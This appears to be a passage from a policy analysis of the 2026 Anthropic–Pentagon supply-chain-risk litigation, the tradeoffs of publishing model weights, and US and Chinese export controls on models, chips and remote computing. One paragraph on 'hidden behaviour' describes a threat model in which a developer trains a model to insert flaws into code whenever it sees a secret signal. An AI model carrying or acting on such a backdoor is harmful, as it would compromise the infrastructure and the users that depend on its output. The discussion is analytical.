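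The government went well beyond ending the contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February and 3 March, a label the government normally uses for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. They told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and they forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

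Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She called the government's record "slim" and found that it had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out that her order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.
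- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, though this ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed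 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### The government's side

The Pentagon has a serious argument that an army that plans its operations around a model needs to know the model will work when the fighting starts. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists the ways a supplier can narrow a state's choices without meaning any harm. The supplier can train the model to refuse certain tasks, change its behaviour in an update, or withdraw it. It may also keep the army from finding out why the model refused something, and officers may gradually adapt their plans to what the supplier allows.

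The majority of a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". But Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use this ability to block work the department considered necessary and covered by the contract. They read the statute as applying to what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

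The evidence that Anthropic would interfere with a model already in use looks weak. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and future updates, and on earlier refusals that the company had since fixed.

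Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on television in November that Anthropic forbids the use of its models for managing battles and developing weapons, although the department's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers. These restrictions are much broader than the two in Anthropic's petition, perhaps because Michael had in mind the terms from before the company's concessions.

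Another argument is that nobody elected Anthropic, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid the army to do something. Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either of the two purposes. If so, the dispute was more about who has the right to decide on such uses than about any planned operation.

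This is a good reason for a government to avoid depending on such a supplier, but a poor reason to try to cut the supplier off from its other customers. Wei and Shu recommend that armies treat every commercial model as replaceable and keep the rules, the records and the final decision in their own systems. If the Pentagon had done this, it could simply have changed models.

The offer to obey the law also protects less than it seems to, because the law was written before any government could read everything its citizens write. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports Amodei's view that the Fourth Amendment already prohibits mass surveillance, but that AI could create situations current law does not cover. He wants new legislation, and possibly a constitutional amendment. A statute would be a better safeguard than a company's terms, because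 elected representatives would write it and it would bind every supplier, but until there is one, those terms may be the only explicit limit.

### What happens to this check when weights are open

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only because it had kept control of Claude's weights. If it had published them, the Pentagon could have run the model on its own machines and trained away any refusals. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, therefore calls open weights the surprising instrument of state control. A government that has the weights does not depend on a supplier's policy, finances or staff. Marks (2026), a retired American general, approves of this independence in *There’s a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*. He argues that no commander would accept a weapon that a private company could alter or switch off overnight, and he wants the armed forces to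 use more open models.

Publishing a model's weights therefore adds one check on power, because journalists, opposition parties and small companies get a model that nobody can take away from them, but it removes another, because the government gets a model that never refuses. Which matters more depends partly on who is more likely to abuse the model. Fear of an AI company is a good reason to want open weights, and a stronger one than fear of the government, because the government has more chips, more data and the police.

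However, a supplier's refusal constrains a government only if the government has no adequate substitute. Small, cheap models can already read messages on a national scale, and an autonomous drone needs a model small enough to fit on board, so the two uses that Anthropic refused are among those that depend least on a frontier model. The Pentagon also has other suppliers, so the refusal probably denied it very little. But the refusal forced the government to defend its demand in public and in court, which it would not have had to do if it had downloaded the model.

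The check would matter more if the withheld model were far ahead of every alternative. But a company with such a model would also be more dangerous, and the government would have much more reason to take control of it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how much pressure a government can already apply. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business. In 2026 the government also ordered the company to suspend foreign access to its models. A company with less money, or a different chief executive, might have given in.

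### The charge of self-interest

Many critics think talk of danger mainly serves companies that keep their models closed. David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to influence regulators, and LeCun accused it of exaggerating risks to obtain rules that would handicap open models. Marks suspects it of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company gets the state to write rules that protect it from competitors. Amodei rejects the charge. He says Anthropic takes positions on policy and presents them to politicians of every party, and he wrote in a July post that it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

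Amodei's denial is hard to fully reconcile with one report. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times found that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, and these models put pressure on both companies' prices. A restriction need not be a ban, so Amodei's statement may be literally true. OpenAI's position is more awkward because it had signed the open letter against restrictions. Anthropic also has more to protect now that it is a public company. It raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

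The letter's other signatories have commercial reasons too. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and that many of the backers would like to reduce the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Publishing a model is not necessarily generous either. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from data on models hosted by Hugging Face that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer, and concludes that companies publish mainly for longer-term returns.

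A motive cannot show that a claim is false. If it could, the same method would refute both sides, and publishing a frontier model would be neither dangerous nor safe. What a motive does affect is how much anyone should learn from the bare fact that a company makes the claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that publishing a certain model would help China a great deal. If the company would warn of this with 90 percent probability whether or not it was true, the warning tells the reader nothing, and the figure stays at 30 percent. It does not fall. If the company would give a false warning only 60 percent of the time, the figure rises to

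0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39.

By the same reasoning, people reveal more about their beliefs when they act against their interests. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence that it believes AI surveillance is dangerous than anything in Amodei's essay, though it doesn't show that the belief is correct. The refusal may also have partly served Anthropic's interests, since a reputation for principle can attract customers and staff.

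Outsiders can check most of the argument for withholding. CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI have measured how far Chinese models trail, and anyone can examine Forethought's reasoning about coups without knowing who paid for it. Motive matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as what an unreleased model can do. A company might exaggerate the model's capabilities to justify keeping it, or understate them to avoid regulation, and only outside testers with access to the model could tell whether it had done either.

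## Limits that governments have placed on model release

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had a general ban on publishing the weights of capable models. Both have tried to control foreigners' access to models mainly through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. These controls work best when officials can check a particular buyer, which they cannot do when anyone can download the model.

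### Why American export law leaves published models alone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls on goods, software and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Releasing controlled knowledge to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. But the regulations generally do not apply to published material, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. Putting a file on the internet for anyone to download counts as publishing it. A developer might therefore need a licence to send its weights to a laboratory in Beijing, but not to post them online, where that laboratory could download them.

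Freedom of speech explains the exemption better than practicality does. A licence for something everyone already has would achieve nothing, but that only explains why people may pass on copies of a published file, not why the first publication needs no licence. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish encryption programs online, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

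Weights are a harder case than source code. Programmers can read and discuss source code, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and explain what they mean, so a court might see publishing weights as closer to handing out a machine. BIS could also try to narrow the exemption, which is in its own regulations. It already controls some encryption software even after publication, though a similar exception for weights would probably be challenged in court.

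### American policy in 2024 and 2025

The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill on export controls for AI, never received a vote in the full House and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. It advised the government to monitor these models and prepare to act, but not to restrict them yet. The report's chapter on foreign states, *Geopolitical Considerations*, lists several ways a rival could gain from the weights of American models, such as avoiding the cost of training and using a model for military work without the developer's knowledge. NTIA also warned that widely available weights could undercut the controls on chips.

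NTIA described the marginal risk to the military balance as "unknown". It noted that OpenAI had caught state-linked hackers using its hosted models, which suggests that adversaries sometimes use closed models even when open ones are available.

An unknown risk does not by itself justify waiting to restrict release, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. Monitoring is reasonable if dangerous abilities appear gradually, or if the government can test a model before its release. Otherwise officials can do little more than record the damage. NTIA also assumed that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, including rivals. That was plausible in 2024 but is no longer true of China.

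The Biden administration took a different approach to closed models in January 2025, its last month in office, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule directly controlled models as well as chips, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. A company needed a licence to export the weights of an advanced closed model to any country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would presume against granting one for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered models trained abroad if the data centre used American AI chips.

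The controls applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Published weights were exempt regardless of training compute, because the department judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Closed models less capable than the best published one were exempt too. This second exemption follows the logic of marginal risk, but it meant that each stronger open model would have loosened the controls on closed ones.

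A threshold based on compute can miss very capable models. GPT-5 would have fallen below this one if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is right.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, but according to National Law Review it only issued a press release and told officials not to enforce the rule. More than a year later the text was still in the federal regulations, and the department still planned to issue a new rule that "will formally rescind" it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress. So in July 2026 the United States still had controls on closed weights that the government could have enforced without new rulemaking.

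The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA and encouraged open models. It argued that they had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and academic research. It left the decision about release to developers and proposed to give startups and researchers better access to compute. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for government tests of the national security risks of frontier models. The administration evidently thought it could encourage open models and still compete against China.

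### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

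The order was a letter that the department never published. National Law Review says the letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on the controls for military-intelligence uses. These controls are meant to keep American goods and technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. They let BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach such a service. The department does not have to consult the public first.

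Letters of this kind usually cover particular goods and destinations, but this one covered all foreigners, including those from allied countries. That seems far too broad if the department was worried about Chinese or Russian intelligence. It may have reasoned that Anthropic could not tell a Chinese intelligence officer using a false name from an ordinary foreign user. But because the department published neither the letter nor its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it had evidence of misuse or was only being cautious.

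The order's legal basis is also open to question. Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers, and a foreign customer received only the model's answers. The government can call this an export only if it treats the use of a model's abilities as a transfer of technology. That is easier to defend when the model writes a working cyberattack than when it corrects a student's essay, but the order did not distinguish between uses.

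On 26 June another letter exempted "certain trusted partners". Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions when the National Law Review article appeared later that month. According to the article, OpenAI had reportedly agreed to give the government a right to approve some of its customers.

The government had restricted two models whose weights Anthropic had never published. If Anthropic had published them, the export regulations, read literally, would not have applied, and the government would have needed another legal basis. American law was therefore strictest on the form of release that gives a developer the most control over its users. Publication would not necessarily have been safer, but the law does not treat a company more leniently for withholding its weights out of fear of a rival state.

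The order also gave foreign customers a reason to distrust hosted models. At the G7 summit in June, France's president Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next", this would hurt both the economies that depend on American AI and the companies that sell it. A bank in Paris that runs an open Chinese model on its own computers does not face this risk. Each time Washington cuts off a hosted model to keep it from adversaries, it may push some users in friendly countries towards models it cannot control.

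### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts 6 AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that would require a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026) summarises the entries, of which the most relevant are:

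| Proposed treatment | AI technology |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | Generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Export prohibited | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as services |
| Export prohibited | High-performance agents used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Licence required | Weights, source code and architecture of the most capable models |
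| Licence required | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set benchmarks |
| Licence required | Models trained on China's "important data" and then offered as services |
| Licence required | Translation of Chinese and minority languages, and recognition of people by voice, above set levels of performance |

Chinese data law distinguishes "important data" from the more sensitive "core data". A company might need a licence for its model's weights even if the training data never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the draft exempts a model from this entry if the important data are lawfully available to the public, or if they make up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the model meets several other conditions.

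For the most capable models, the draft has three alternative criteria:

- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights
- its capability is at a leading world level

Accounts of the last criterion differ. Akin describes it as a place in the global top ten "in certain capabilities" at the time of export. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reads the ministries' note more broadly, so that a model could qualify through overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency. It adds that the ministries do not say whose rankings count. On this broader reading, an ordinary model could require a licence just because it is widely used.

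The compute criterion would not have covered any Chinese models at first. ChinaTalk, using figures from Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion weights: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.

A model can pass the size threshold while using relatively little compute if it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Training takes roughly 6 operations per active weight per token. One of the Qwen models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion weights, of which its name indicates that 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, an illustrative figure, the training took

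6 × 95 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

A model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would have needed about 25 times as much compute and easily passed the compute threshold. Counting weights is therefore a better way to identify frontier Chinese models, though ChinaTalk notes that a laboratory could avoid the rule by building a model with just under 2 trillion weights.

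### Publication and hosted access under the draft

China's proposed export controls on AI would treat open models leniently. The Commerce Ministry told reporters that the controls would not cover AI technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers (answers reproduced in IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). A company open-sourcing a restricted technology for the first time could get an automatic licence, essentially as soon as it filed the paperwork. The ministry has not published every detail of this procedure, which would start only once the final catalogue is in force.

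Even an automatic licence would give the state advance notice of a release, which it does not have today, if every developer had to file before publishing a large model. Officials could also change the procedure later. Akin describes the automatic licences as available for restricted technologies, so a developer could not rely on one to publish a prohibited attack tool.

Foreigners could still use Chinese models on Chinese companies' servers. The ministry says that a company does not export a restricted model's technology by offering the model through an app or a programming interface, or by putting a lightweight version on a customer's device. Installing the full model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud might also get an automatic licence.

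This is almost the reverse of the American position in June. The United States stopped foreigners from using two hosted models, while American law exempts published weights. The Chinese draft would leave hosted use alone and control the transfer of weights, with an easy route for publication. The two governments probably have different worries. The American order was about what foreigners might do with a model, which they can do without having the weights. The Chinese draft is at least partly about keeping competitors from copying Chinese technology, and hosted access reveals less of that technology than the weights do.

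The proposal's registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register with the Commerce Ministry first, even if the export had already begun. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the cases that require registration: selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, giving foreigners control of its owner, and anything else the ministry specifies. The exporter must state the recipient, country, purpose and expected value.

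It is unclear whether this applies to publishing weights. A developer that posts a model online licenses it to anyone in the world, but has no recipient to name. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. It also says that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with interim registration, and suggests that the ministry is collecting data before it decides what to license.

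The consultation closed on 15 November. A commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), then defended the proposal as routine and not directed at any country. Later that month, eight government departments issued a plan for trade in services. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》服務貿易發展「十五五」規劃發布*, the plan promotes the sale of cloud and large-model services abroad and encourages AI companies to expand there as long as they prevent technology from leaking. This fits the draft's preference for hosted access. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes a proposal.

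### Chinese releases before and after the draft

Some Chinese laboratories became more cautious in the autumn. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had announced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

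The timing makes the draft a plausible cause, but the companies had other reasons too. Z.AI, for example, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm through their cyber abilities, and later through their biological ones. American companies had already restricted their most capable cyber models, which made it easier for Chinese companies to do the same without losing customers. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, because it can then charge everyone who uses it.

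Open releases continued as well. On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, iFlyTek published Spark-X2.6, a model with 293 billion weights, as Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (2026) reported. In November unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) described an open model with 285 billion weights from the state-owned China Telecom. Both are about a seventh of the size that would require a licence, so their release is little evidence of how the draft affects the largest models. ChinaTalk points out that the draft could speed up some releases, because large models published before the rules take effect would be outside the controls.

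If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models, the Chinese state could still obtain them. But small governments and criminals would lose their source of models close to the leading ones, so an American decision to withhold models would affect them more. Alibaba's choice and two models with weaker cyber capabilities are too little evidence that Chinese laboratories are stopping.

### The strategic case for publishing

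The strongest national security argument for publication is that people will use open models whoever publishes them, and it is better that they not use China's. According to National Law Review, Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the tokens processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than one billion times and were the basis for about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

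These figures probably exaggerate Chinese influence. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and prices, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider and don't appear in its statistics. A download may be only an automated test. The Hugging Face figure is harder to dismiss, because someone who builds on Qwen has chosen to use it.

The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, a Chinese model, and Singapore moved its national model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base. Governments pay for such "sovereign" models to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers, yet these two start from Chinese weights. More than a third of the sovereign projects that use an open model are built on American models.

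NTIA said in 2024 that if more of the world used American open models, other countries would have less reason to build their own industry or use models from rival states, and the United States would have more influence over international norms. It said cooperation on open models could also strengthen ties with allies and partners, including South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland. NTIA hoped that American models would also help spread democratic values, but acknowledged that they might not. A police force can train any open model for its own purposes, as Chinese researchers did for the army when they built ChatBIT.

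Influence over standards is the most credible of these benefits. Programmers write tools for the models they use, universities teach with them, and companies adjust their products to the way those models work. If most of this effort goes into Qwen, users will switch to an American alternative only if it is noticeably better. The effect could also reach hardware. China Telecom trained its model on 8,192 Huawei chips, and if Chinese developers also optimise their models to run on Huawei chips, foreign users may become more willing to buy the chips. This would help China with its main weakness, the shortage of computing power, though probably slowly.

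Another argument for publishing a model is that it would help the armed forces of the developer's own country. The American army could run an open American model on its own machines without depending on the developer, and small defence contractors and allied armies could build on it without negotiating with the developer. Most of these benefits do not require publication, because a developer can deliver the weights to the Pentagon under a contract and keep them from everyone else. Publication would extend access to contractors and allies who could not get such a contract, and would let outside researchers examine the model and perhaps find faults before the enemy does. However, it would also give the rival's army the same model at the same time.

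### Why wide adoption is not military strength

Even if half the world used American open models, the United States would not necessarily have a stronger army. A Brazilian hospital that summarises its records with Qwen does not help the Chinese navy find submarines. Adoption gives the developer's country power only if that country gets something from users, such as money, information or obedience. Open weights are a poor way to get these, because users pay nothing, keep their data to themselves and need nobody's permission. Hosted models give a government much more leverage, as the June 2026 order demonstrated.

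Hidden behaviour could be an exception, because a developer might train a model to insert flaws into the programs it writes whenever it sees a secret signal. If that model wrote software for ports and power companies around the world, the developer's government would have a way into many systems at once. The developer would have to hide the behaviour from everyone who studies or retrains the weights, and discovery would ruin its reputation. Still, this risk is a better military reason to worry about dependence on Chinese models than their download figures are, and it also gives other countries a reason to distrust American models.

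The influence argument also does not show that American companies should publish their very best models. Foreign users who want an open model can only choose among those that exist, so to compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an American company needs one that is about as good, or a little better and cheaper to run. Such a model would add almost nothing to what the Chinese state already has, unlike a model half a year ahead of China's best. A government could therefore encourage open models to gain influence and still ask companies not to publish their frontier models. The Action Plan did not make this distinction, perhaps because no American company was proposing to publish a frontier model.

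### The stated reasons and the four premises

None of these measures was based on a published claim that AI could give a state permanent military superiority. NTIA wrote only that the weights of American models could enhance a rival's military and intelligence capabilities, perhaps substantially. The June 2026 order reportedly invoked military intelligence, a concern that has more to do with strong rivals than with criminals, but the department never publicly explained the danger.

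The Chinese Commerce Ministry's stated reasons are closer to the argument about terrorists and hackers. It warned that AI tools for writing malicious code could be used to attack China's infrastructure, defence industry and government, and that non-state actors or "malicious entities" might obtain them. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) added that the controls aim to prevent an outflow of core technology. A country can want that for purely commercial reasons, without believing that its technology would let another country win a war.

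Governments have rarely cited repression as a reason for these limits. The sponsors of the ENFORCE Act spoke of China's surveillance state, but the Action Plan's encouragement of open models and the reported basis of the June order had nothing to do with protecting foreign citizens from their own governments. China's draft would restrict the export of translation technology for minority languages, the kind of tool that helps police monitor Uyghurs and Tibetans. ChinaTalk classifies this restriction as a matter of state security. The Chinese state would still have the technology, so the restriction would not protect the people that state monitors.

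American officials have been more definite about whether publishing particular technologies helps a rival than about whether publishing open models in general does. They treated the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as worth guarding, but found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. The American and Chinese governments have also, at least so far, rejected the premise that the benefits of withholding most models outweigh the drawbacks. The United States wants other countries to adopt its technology, and China has caught up partly by publishing, so both would lose something by closing their models.

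The two governments' restraint is weak evidence that publishing a far superior model would be safe, because no company has forced either government to decide whether to allow it. The US government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release, although Anthropic still held the weights and could monitor every user. It would presumably have been more alarmed if Anthropic had announced that it was about to publish the weights.

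## Measures aimed at chips, copying and theft

Even if publishing a frontier model would help a rival state, a narrower measure might keep the capability from that state with fewer drawbacks, without forbidding anyone to publish a model. A government could limit the rival's supply of chips. Developers could stop it from distilling their hosted models and protect their weights from theft.

### Why a shortage of chips matters

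The case for chip controls rests on the scaling laws, an observed pattern in which models' errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers train larger models on more data. But each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute, so a laboratory with a tenth of its competitor's chips cannot catch up just by training for a few extra weeks. This is why Amodei, in his July post for Anthropic, puts controls on chips first.

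Better methods can make up for some of the missing chips. American AI computing power is roughly 16 times China's. If methods improve threefold every year, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute would need about 2.5 years (log 16 ÷ log 3) to build what its competitor can build today. Yet the best Chinese models trail by only about half a year. Distillation, published methods and rented chips probably explain part of the difference. The lag is also shorter because American compute is divided among several companies, which use much of it to serve customers.

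That division weakens Amodei's claim that China "cannot" build more powerful models without American chips. Suppose that the leading American company has a fifth of the country's AI compute and spends a tenth of its share on its largest training run. That run uses 2 percent of American compute, which equals about 32 percent of China's. To match it, the Chinese government could requisition a third of the country's chips for one secret project. This would leave the rest of its AI industry short of chips and few chips for experiments, so the project might well fail, but the shortage would not make it impossible.

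A state also needs chips to run a model it has obtained. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slowdowns and dropped connections in the summer of 2025, when Moonshot admitted that its new Kimi K2 was extremely slow. The article suggests that the chip shortage encourages Chinese companies to publish their models, because foreign firms with better chips can then run them for customers. If so, controls on chips may have increased the number of capable open models.

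### Where Chinese developers get their chips

Chinese companies can buy chips from domestic makers, buy the American chips that the US government allows, smuggle in banned ones, or rent computing time abroad.

China's own chips are improving but scarce. In 2025 Huawei's chips matched Nvidia's best in some respects, but Huawei made fewer than Nvidia did. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training.

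Smuggling has been large enough to matter. According to Mint, banned chips worth $1 billion entered China in a few months of 2025. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips. If they were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and all in one place, they could perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second and repeat GPT-5's estimated training run in two and a half months. However, smugglers probably sold them to many buyers.

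American policy has also varied. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it possible to license sales to China of the H200, a chip that does arithmetic as fast as the H100. The rule, published on govinfo, requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that American customers have enough of the chips and that the buyer has adequate security.

Renting computing time was the easiest way around the controls. In October 2023 the department barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether the ban covered a data centre that only rented computing time to such a company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and new data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

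### The rule of November 2026

An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*.

An exporter needs a licence under the new section 744.24 to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000" units of processing performance to certain companies. The rule applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries under American arms embargoes.

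The unit, total processing performance, is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A data centre therefore passes the threshold when it provides the equivalent of 758 H100s.

If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 757 H100s could repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released in November 2025, in about 160 days. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of China's largest so far, would take them about two years. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for experiments and older kinds of model, but not for a competitive new flagship.

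A company could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", separate sites that work as a single pooled resource. Several unconnected sites might each stay below the threshold, but a laboratory could not easily train one large model across them, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The rule also covers a foreign firm that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

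To enforce this, the department relies on sellers to find out who their customers' customers are. A seller must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its clients, including who owns them, and the department will presume that a seller knew of a violation if it went ahead after a data centre refused to answer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator also needs permission to start using chips already abroad for covered customers. Some operators that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department decides case by case.

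To address smuggling, the rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. It will make it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips designed by Chinese companies.

One gap is that the rule does not apply to computing time rented from a data centre inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. Its legal basis may be another weakness. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover computing power provided as a service, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over such services. BIS now says that the 2023 control already applied when a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre. A company that rented out chips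 in reliance on the old advice would have a good reason to challenge that interpretation.

The rule tightened American controls on chips, but it also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced licensing requirement for closed model weights.

### Reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

A week later, Reuters reported that two leading Chinese developers expected delays (republished in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but an unnamed source said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of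 2027.

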